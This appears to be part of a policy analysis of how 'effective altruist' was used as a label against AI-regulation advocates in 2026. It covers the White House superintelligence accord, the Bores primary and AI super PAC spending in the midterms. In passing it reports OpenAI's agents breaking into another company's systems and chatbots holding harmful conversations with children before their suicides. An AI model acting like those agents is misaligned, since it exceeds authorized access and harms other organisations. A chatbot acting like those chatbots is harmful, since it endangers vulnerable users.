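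Karnofsky's career counts as work for an EA organization, though that is a personal tie and not one shared by the whole company. The early money counts as direct funding, but it was an investment, made at least partly for profit. The marriage doesn't fit any of the grades. These ties make it fair to call Anthropic a company with deep roots in effective altruism. Calling its leaders effective altruists today contradicts their own account, and a role in the movement's early days doesn't establish what they believe now.

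Strom (2026) went further in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, a column for the conservative site HotAir. "Financial" has some basis, because Bankman-Fried invested in Anthropic. But he did so before FTX collapsed in 2022, so the investment does little to explain why Anthropic wanted a slowdown in 2026.

dossier.today's *The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control* makes the best case that these ties were relevant to the Pentagon's dispute. It argues that effective altruists believe they can calculate the correct moral position, and that some of them then assume the authority to override constitutional processes. People can reasonably object to a private company deciding how an elected government uses a technology, but that objection applies to any supplier with conditions in its contract, whatever its executives believe. Anthropic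 also had no power to stop the Pentagon from buying a different model.

### Sanders and Bannon at one conference

On September 15, the day after Trump called the danger a hoax, Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon spoke one after the other at a conference in Washington. Sanders said that AI could escape human control with potentially catastrophic results. Bannon said Sanders had done "a great job of summarizing the risk".

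Shepard and Birnbaum report that Sanders wanted Congress to act and planned a bill to ban superintelligent AI, while Bannon thought legislation would take too long and wanted Trump to use his executive powers. Both attacked the concentration of power among AI billionaires, including those who had just called for caution. Bannon accused the AI companies' chief executives of wanting the public to bear the risks, and possibly pay for bailouts, while they kept the profits. Sanders welcomed Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises to slow down but said they weren't enough.

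Other speakers had different concerns. Two parents whose children had killed themselves described the harmful conversations the children had had with chatbots beforehand. The actress Ashley Judd discussed how AI can reflect bias against women, a subject AI ethics researchers had been raising for years. The economist Daron Acemoglu also attended.

Critics could point to the conference's organizer, the Future of Life Institute, which they count as part of the EA network. An organizer chooses the speakers, so the program is partly evidence of the coalition that the institute wanted people to see. But accepting an invitation does not establish even a weak tie to effective altruism. Sanders and Bannon shared a position with some effective altruists but had no closer visible connection to them, and Sanders's proposed ban went well beyond the transparency rules and audits that Amodei had requested.

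The same day, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, ruled out a moratorium on AI development because, he said, "We will lose the race." But he had also said that lawmakers might need to impose guardrails, so anyone who equated support for AI rules with effective altruism would have had trouble classifying him.

### Whether effective altruists staged the alarm

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long worked toward artificial general intelligence, thought reporters had misunderstood Coxon's resignation when they described him as a programmer who had become alarmed by his own work. According to Goertzel, Coxon had feared AI before he joined OpenAI or Anthropic, belonged to an organized group of "doomers" and effective altruists, and chose when to go public with their help. Goertzel still thought Coxon was sincere and technically accomplished.

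If that history is right, reporters should have included it, because someone who changes his mind after seeing the evidence is more persuasive than someone who always held the view. But the history doesn't make the warning false, and it doesn't account for Altman or Musk, who weren't relying on a young researcher to learn what their own systems could do.

Wang claims more broadly that effective altruists used the OpenAI incident, the employees' letter and the resignation to win support for a slowdown. He notes that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave the letter organizational support, and he traces both to the movement.

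The evidence that Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has links to effective altruism is convincing. Hedley has had an account on the EA Forum since 2015, spoke at an EA conference in 2016, and was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. Wang adds that Longview received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, but this isn't evidence about Hedley, because the fund collapsed with FTX well before Hedley became a director.

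The evidence about Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, is weak. He worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress and whose founder is, according to Wang, an effective altruist. He also donated to a political committee that gets most of its money from a group funded mainly by Anthropic, but this shows only that he shares some of Anthropic's political aims.

Wang has a stronger point about Encode, which had backed SB 1047 in California and HB 286 in Utah. He found that Encode's public list of supporters includes Jaan Tallinn's fund, Survival and Flourishing. That is a much more direct link to EA money than the one Jordan Schachtel had drawn from Encode to Moskovitz.

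So people with EA ties helped organize the letter, and effective altruism probably explains why they were ready to do it so soon after the incident with OpenAI's agents. But the letter disclosed both nonprofits' support, and Wang has no comparable evidence about the 1,300 employees who signed. Organizing a letter in response to such an incident is also ordinary political work.

### Critics of the movement who want more regulation

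Some of the harshest attacks on effective altruism that autumn came from people who opposed Trump's AI policy. Futrelle called the administration's theory a conspiracy theory, but also thought the movement's excesses were "far worse" than its fear of AI. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, in The New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified an oligarchy they wanted to build. On this view, effective altruists are too useful to technology billionaires, whereas Sacks complained that they were trying to restrain the industry.

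*Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (Greenwood, 2026) defends regulation and mocks some of the people asking for it. Greenwood's model is drone regulation, a slow, dull process in which aviation experts studied realistic dangers, such as collisions with passenger jets, and then wrote rules. Greenwood then imagines a government that had instead paid new graduates and eccentric bloggers to worry about superintelligent dogs flying drones into people. The joke is unfair to some AI safety research, given that OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company. But the essay shows that someone can despise the movement's style and still want strict rules from competent regulators.

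Émile Torres, who had earlier supported a moratorium on AI, agreed with the White House memo's description of Anthropic. *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) calls the company "basically an EA organization" and says its public offering will send billions of dollars to a harmful movement. Torres and the memo's writer used nearly the same description of Anthropic to support opposite policies on AI regulation.

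In November, Connor Williams, who wants strict limits on AI, objected that the movement is too soft on it. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that effective altruists have grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that humanists should lead instead. The claim about closeness to AI companies has evidence behind it, since EA donors helped start Anthropic and many effective altruists work at the leading labs. A movement whose members build AI and may profit from it has a conflict of interest when it advises governments on how much to restrict AI.

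In *Suicidal Compassion*, also published on AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks warned that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. The ideas he attacked are associated with effective altruism. Yet Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which helped start Humans First, a group that Sacks's side had treated as a front for the movement.

Members of the movement disagree about AI too. Olvera (2026), a member, writes in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that many effective altruists, including some who work on AI safety, don't believe AI will kill everyone. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis but that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety". Both have an interest in improving the movement's image, though the figures on its spending support them.

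A person's view of effective altruism is therefore a poor guide to their position on AI rules. Torres, Greenwood and Williams reject the movement and want AI restricted, while some of its members build AI for a living. Critics' motives also vary. One Democratic donor who told Axios that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous" had invested in an AI company.

### The White House accord

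On September 29, two weeks after the "Americanism" post, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no legal duties (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), but it refers to possible future laws.

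Amodei called the accord "a start". Sacks said that, thanks to Trump, the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Trump wanted Amodei's signature five days after Axios reported on the memo that accused Amodei of helping to build a cultish movement.

The accord's commitments overlap with what supporters of regulation had requested. Amodei had asked policymakers in his essay to encourage outside audits, and SB 1047 would have required them annually. The White House's request for outside audits is hard to reconcile with the claim that they are part of a dystopian ideology.

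The administration could answer that it had never opposed safety measures, only a slowdown and new legal restrictions. The accord is consistent with that answer, because the companies agreed to police themselves and nobody agreed to pause. A promise also differs from a law, because a regulator can't fine a company for abandoning a promise when it becomes expensive. On this reading, the administration objected to compulsion, and "effective altruist" was a misleading name for the people who wanted it, since they included Sanders and, the year before, 40 state attorneys general.

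The word "hoax" is harder to reconcile with the accord. Trump had applied it to the idea of robots taking over, which a person can reject while still wanting controls on agents that break into other companies' systems. But in his broader posts he dismissed the fear of AI in general, which left no obvious reason for four layers of controls.

Politics may explain more than doctrine. Nolan and Forlini observe that this administration rarely speaks with one voice on AI, and Sacks, Michael and the officials who negotiated the accord may have wanted different things. The OpenAI incident had also made it hard to do nothing. Attacking effective altruists let Trump reject the companies' warnings as ideology, and two weeks later the accord let him present safety as his own achievement. Curi and Caputo's sources said Trump's surrogates found Amodei an easy foil because of his politics and his focus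 on safety, which suggests they chose the target at least partly because it was useful.

On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. By October 20 the State Department had extended the change to emails, speeches, websites and job titles, according to *State Department orders staff to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). AI safety advocates had used "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities, so under the new usage Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence would sound like a proposal to ban all AI.

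The accord originally had no timetable. An administration task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), and met the six companies on December 3 to set dates for four of the accord's goals. By December 31, each company must have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). A company that misses them faces no penalty.

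## The 2026 elections: legislators as targets, and what the label achieved

In November 2025, the AI industry's super PAC network, Leading the Future, chose Alex Bores as its first target, ten months before the Trump administration took up the label. Bores, a Democratic member of New York's State Assembly, had written an AI safety bill. He lost a congressional primary in June 2026, but the winner had co-sponsored the same bill. In November, the AI industry's committees lost most of the close races they entered. There is little sign that the words "effective altruist" swayed voters in either election. They may have had more effect on officials and activists, though there is little evidence of that either.

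### Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

Bores is a former Palantir engineer, and according to Fortune (2026) he cited ethical concerns when he left. In the Assembly he was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, which resembled California's SB 1047. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group that supported the bill, described its terms as of November 2025. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing. Developers would have to publish safety plans, report incidents within 72 hours, and hold back models that posed a risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Encode AI and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill, which became law in December with changes.

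Effective altruists openly supported Bores when he ran for the Manhattan seat of the retiring Jerry Nadler. From October 2025 they urged one another to give him the legal maximum of $3,500 for the primary, because they expected him to champion laws against catastrophic risk in Congress. Some canvassed for him, and some also admired his record on animal welfare. These donations are direct funding, though from individuals and not from a grantmaker. The donors chose him because he had already written the bill, so their support is poor evidence about where his views came from.

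An opponent could therefore have said, accurately, that effective altruists were paying for part of Bores's campaign. Leading the Future's spokesmen didn't say this in their statements to reporters. In NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*, the group's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, argues for a single national framework and accuses unnamed groups of making Chinese dominance possible. Individual critics may well have called Bores an effective altruist online.

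The advertisements took a different line. NOTUS reports that an early one attacked his support for AI regulation. Later ones, according to his campaign, accused him of secretly working for the AI industry and criticized his years at Palantir, although Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was a Leading the Future donor. That is almost the opposite of calling someone a doomer. Professional campaigners with millions of dollars to spend evidently thought Manhattan Democrats would care more about Palantir than about a philosophical movement. Illinois was similar. AP found that ads from AI and cryptocurrency committees in the Democratic primaries there mostly promised to fight Trump and only occasionally alluded to the committees' industries.

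### The June primary

Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, beat Bores 39 percent to 35 with most of the vote counted, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026). NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* called the result one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election.

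It is hard to give the group much credit for Bores's defeat. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reports that it spent $8 million against him, while committees that favored AI regulation spent $19 million for him. About $11 million of that came from Public First Action, which Anthropic helps finance, according to West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race*. A committee funded by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting Lasher. Outside spending was therefore nearly equal on the two sides, and Lasher had already been the favorite.

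Bores's allies argued that the attacks had helped him. Nathan Calvin of Encode said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores was polling in the single digits until Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. The attacks did bring him national press coverage. But little-known candidates often rise during a campaign, and Bores also had $19 million of outside help, which few such candidates get.

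The industry gained nothing on policy. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on building data centers. In his victory speech he told both AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

Adam Kovacevich, founder of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted them to know that anyone who regulated AI without consulting the industry would become a target, while Public First wanted to assure them of support. Its founder, Brad Carson, told NOTUS that candidates should know they needn't fear the "Death Star" if they took an interest in AI policy.

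Lasher supported the same law and won in Manhattan, so a legislator could conclude that supporting it was safe. But the industry spent money against the bill's lead sponsor and mostly ignored its co-sponsor, so a cautious legislator might also conclude that it is better to vote for such a bill than to write one.

### The November results

AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections by November 6, according to Gage. The industry's side spent $27.9 million and its opponents $44.4 million. In late June the industry's side had spent about $22 million and its opponents about $28 million, so the opponents spent far more in the last four months. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) found that only 5 percent of AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the committees had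 noticed how much the public disliked AI.

The industry's opponents have different donors and different aims.

| Network | Main donors | November record |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Lost a Senate race in South Carolina and House races in Montana and North Carolina; won one contested House race in Florida, and safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and its researchers | Its four Democrats won; four of its five Republicans lost |
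| Guardrails Alliance | AI-industry employees, two unions of teachers and professors | All five of its targets lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic donors | All six of its targets lost |

The label comes closest to fitting Public First, the safety network. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's affiliated nonprofit, and Dario Amodei gave $1 million to the network itself. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the gift on elections, though a restricted gift can free a group's other money for that use. On a broad reading, Anthropic's roots in effective altruism make this at least indirect EA funding.

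Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together are progressive populist groups. Rob Flaherty, a former official of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, helps lead Tomorrow Together. Some of the AI-industry employees who fund Guardrails Alliance may be effective altruists, but teachers' unions are not part of the movement, and the label would be wrong for much of the $44.4 million.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, was one of Public First's winning Democrats. Opponents had described his bill as an EA project in 2024, and San Francisco elected him to Congress in 2026.

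These records look decisive, and the losers' critics treated them that way. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Public First called the outcome "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts cryptocurrency and AI committees together and finds that their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. The committees had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Most of that was presumably cryptocurrency money, since Gage's total for AI could cover little of it. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes the committees' good overall record to safe seats, which their candidates were always going to win.

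But Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats in November and won control of Congress. Among the candidates Gage names, party predicts the result better than the source of the money does. All the Democrats he or she names won except Jimmy Gomez of California, and the only Republican to win was Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. In the Florida race, Democrat Jared Moskowitz, backed by Leading the Future, beat Republican Scott Singer, backed by Public First, which was a victory for the industry's side on AI policy.

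The populists' perfect record also calls for caution. It covers ten candidates, not eleven, because both committees targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans, and only Gomez's defeat is hard to explain that way. Measuring the effect of the money would require comparing these candidates with similar ones in similar districts whom no AI committee supported or attacked.

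AI may have contributed to the wave. Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger about data centers helped Democrats in key races. Voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and 56 percent of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. A few months earlier, Blue Rose Research had found that AI ranked only 29th among 39 issues in importance, as Rogelberg reports. Wording probably explains some of the difference, since the exit poll asked about AI and data centers together, and a person can resent a data center for its electricity use without having a view on frontier models.

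This evidence does not isolate the effect of calling people effective altruists, especially where the ads were about Palantir or Trump. The label could have lowered trust in a bill by discrediting its backers, shifted debate from the bill's clauses to the backers' motives, deterred Republicans from joining the coalition, or divided it.

### Trust in a bill

Most Americans don't know what effective altruism is. Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. Twelve percent said they had heard of effective altruism, but 8 percent said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had invented. Rethink Priorities asked those who thought they understood effective altruism to explain it. Only 1 to 2 percent of all adults showed any real knowledge of it, and fewer than 1 percent passed a stricter test. Four percent had heard of Open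 Philanthropy.

Among people who did know the movement, 65 to 70 percent had a positive view of it and 20 to 28 percent a negative one. Those who had heard of FTX rated the movement lower. The researchers then described effective altruism to people who hadn't heard of it, as a philosophy and community that uses evidence to find the best ways of doing good. Fifty-seven percent reacted favorably and 7 percent unfavorably. Fifty percent of Republicans were favorable, compared with 67 percent of Democrats, and Republican support had fallen more since the 2024 survey.

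Rethink Priorities is part of the movement, and its description of effective altruism left out everything critics complain about, so the favorable reactions are an upper limit. The survey also predates the administration's September 2026 campaign, which may have made the name much better known. Still, voters who have never heard of effective altruism can't distrust a bill because of it until someone explains the term, and any damage would come from that explanation.

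An experiment on attacks against scientists shows which explanations might work. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) gave each participant 24 scientific claims. Twelve were distractors, and the other 12 were invented or obscure so that nobody would already have a firm opinion about them. Six of those 12 appeared alone, and each of the other six came with a sentence attacking the research, the researcher or both. For example, one claim was that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers, and the conflict-of-interest version added that the scientist had been a paid consultant to the manufacturer for more than eight years.

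Participants rated each claim from 1 (strongly favor) to 6 (strongly oppose). The researchers subtracted each rating from the average rating the same claim received when it appeared alone. They ran the experiment first with 439 students and then with 199 adults from an online panel. The table gives the average loss of support in points.

| Content of the added sentence | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
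| The study had a flaw | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The scientist faked data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The scientist faked data in an earlier paper | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Colleagues thought the scientist sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The first four attacks did about equal damage, with no statistically significant differences among them. The last two had no significant effect. So telling people that a scientist had a financial interest hurt a claim about as much as telling them that the study was flawed, while attacks on competence did almost nothing.

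Opponents have used "effective altruist" to make both kinds of attack. Sacks's claim that billionaires are paying for propaganda is about motives and money. The version about shrimp and digital minds portrays the movement as foolish or strange, which is closer to an attack on competence. If the result applies here, attacks on motives and money should reduce support for a bill somewhat, and attacks on competence should have very little effect.

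There are good reasons to doubt that the experiment's result carries over fully. Participants had no prior opinion about foot powder, but many Americans have one about AI. Participants also could not check the scientist's data and had to rely on his honesty, whereas anyone can read a bill, even if few voters do. The consultant stood to gain if people believed the claim. An EA donor who pays for work on AI risk may gain nothing from it, although Anthropic is a closer match to the consultant. Nobody in the experiment answered the accusation, but in a real campaign the accused group can reply that the accuser's money comes from AI investors.

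That reply would find a receptive audience. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 74 percent of Americans said they didn't trust the leaders of AI companies and 91 percent wanted safety guardrails. Even if only 30 percent of respondents were Republicans, and everyone who didn't want guardrails was a Republican, about 70 percent of Republicans must have wanted them. That fits the 2025 Pew poll in which the two parties were almost equally concerned about AI. NOTUS reports that in a Gallup poll the same year, 80 percent of Americans favored AI safety even if it slowed development.

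Nolan and Forlini observe that opposition to AI seems to have grown since the administration began attacking effective altruism. It might have grown more without the attacks, and the incident with OpenAI's agents was fresh in people's minds. But if the attacks were meant to reduce public trust in AI regulation, the polls show no sign that they worked. A proper test would ask voters whether they support the same bill, described with and without a sentence about its EA backers.

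Officials are a more likely audience for the label. Rethink Priorities found that awareness of effective altruism was higher among men, people aged 25 to 45, people with high incomes and graduates of elite universities. Many people who work in Congress, technology companies and the political press fit this description. That may explain why the label appears in White House memos and on X but apparently not in the ads that Manhattan voters saw.

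Even among officials, there is no documented case of a bill failing because of the label. Neither Newsom's veto message for SB 1047 nor the White House memo against Utah's HB 286 mentioned the movement. An official might be influenced by an argument and leave it out of a public explanation, but showing that would require other evidence, such as emails or interviews.

### From clauses to motives

The label did change what people talked about. After the incident with OpenAI's agents, writers investigated who had helped organize the employees' letter and how long those people had known effective altruists. Nolan and Forlini had to devote much of an article about AI policy to explaining who the effective altruists were. They describe the attacks on the movement as a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI "before it hardens into legislation". A reader could follow the dispute about effective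 altruists without learning what an outside audit involves or how quickly a developer must report an incident.

Supporters of regulation question their opponents' motives just as readily. When Leading the Future named Bores as its target, the Tech Oversight Project's director, Sacha Haworth, said that anyone whom Big Tech billionaires attack by name is "probably doing the right thing". Bores told NOTUS that the industry's donors wanted "unbridled control" over American workers and schools. Guardrails Alliance says its goal is to make AI money politically toxic. By the primary, the RAISE Act's clauses had become a minor subject, and the two sides in Manhattan were accusing each other of serving AI companies, a dispute in which the word "altruist" played no visible part.

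The label probably added to a quarrel about money that would have happened anyway. That quarrel may also hurt the industry more than its opponents. If conflicts of interest lower trust as much as Barnes and colleagues found, investors who stand to make billions from AI have more to lose from a debate about motives than a nonprofit does. The investors' committees seem to have recognized this when they advertised about other subjects.

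Legislators were harder to distract with the label. In California and Utah, officials mostly justified their decisions with arguments about the bills themselves. A better measure of the label's effect on public debate would be the share of news coverage of a bill that dealt with its clauses, before and after opponents began using the label.

### Republicans who might have joined

One would expect the label to work best on Republicans. They already viewed the idea of effective altruism less favorably, and after September 2026 their own president's officials were using the label. A Republican who supported an AI bill risked looking like an ally of a left-leaning movement that the Pentagon had contrasted with "Americanism".

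The stalemate in Congress fits this explanation. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus on AI legislation on September 15, the day after Trump called the danger a hoax. But it attributed this to Trump's opposition to regulation, which would discourage Republicans whatever words he used. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) had already described federal bills as stalled in June, even though members of both parties agreed that Congress should make more rules.

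Campaign money is another rival explanation. Paul Jorgensen, who studies campaign finance at the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the AI committees' spending would "certainly have an effect" on how members of Congress vote. By April, some of Bores's supporters believed that Leading the Future's threat was already working, based on what they heard from friends who worked on AI policy in Washington. Their evidence is hearsay, and it concerns fear of attack ads, not fear of being called an effective altruist.

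Several Republicans were not deterred. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders on September 15 for a vote on their AI bill. Doug Fiefia, who had defied the White House over Utah's HB 286, campaigned against AI super PACs and won his state Senate race that summer. He told Axios that he would keep working on the same issues. Members of Congress from both parties formed a new AI caucus before the end of the year.

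But these are only the people who spoke up. A Republican who considered sponsoring a bill and quietly decided against it leaves no record, so counting public defiance understates deterrence. Four Republicans whom Public First supported lost, which may also discourage others, even if the Democratic wave was the cause. Most likely, Trump's opposition deterred some Republicans and the label gave them a convenient reason to go along with him.

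### Coalitions and donors

Humans First is the strongest case of the label dividing a coalition. Its left and right wings separated a month after Sacks attacked it, though its members also had practical reasons to part. Nolan and Forlini report a wider worry that attacks on effective altruism could destroy the common ground forming between left and right on AI rules.

That had not happened by the end of 2026. In the November races that Gage lists, neither populist committee targeted a candidate whom Public First supported. Guardrails Alliance attacked two of the Republicans whom Leading the Future was trying to elect, so in practice the populists and the safety network had the same opponent. Unions, parents' groups and conservative activists also kept working for AI rules after years of hearing that the cause belonged to effective altruists.

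The coalition's real divisions are over AI money and the EA movement's priorities. Populists who want AI money to be politically toxic can't easily make an exception for Anthropic's, and Lasher made none. AI ethics researchers had objected to the movement's priorities since 2022, well before its opponents built a campaign around them. Tying every AI bill to Anthropic or EA donors may worsen these disagreements, but it didn't create them.

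Ordinary voters don't seem to see these camps as rivals, so if the label divides anyone, it is more likely to divide the staff of organizations than the people whose support they want. When Rethink Priorities asked American adults about three views of AI in another survey, respondents agreed most with the view that AI could seriously endanger humanity and needs oversight or even a pause. They also supported the view that present harms such as bias and loss of privacy deserve more attention than speculative ones, and they tended to reject accelerating development as much as possible.

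Donors have more at stake than voters because their names are public. Effective altruists raised money for Bores even as they warned one another that donating might harm their careers. The warnings could reflect fear of the label, but a donation to any Democrat might hurt someone who hoped to work for a Republican administration.

The industry's money came before the administration's campaign. Leading the Future had more than $100 million when it started in August 2025, and Kovacevich thinks its founders were responding to Anthropic's support for state AI laws. That is a dispute between competitors over legislation, and investors would have had reason to fund the network even if nobody had heard of effective altruism. The network finished the 2026 elections with more than $20 million unspent and says it will continue through 2028.
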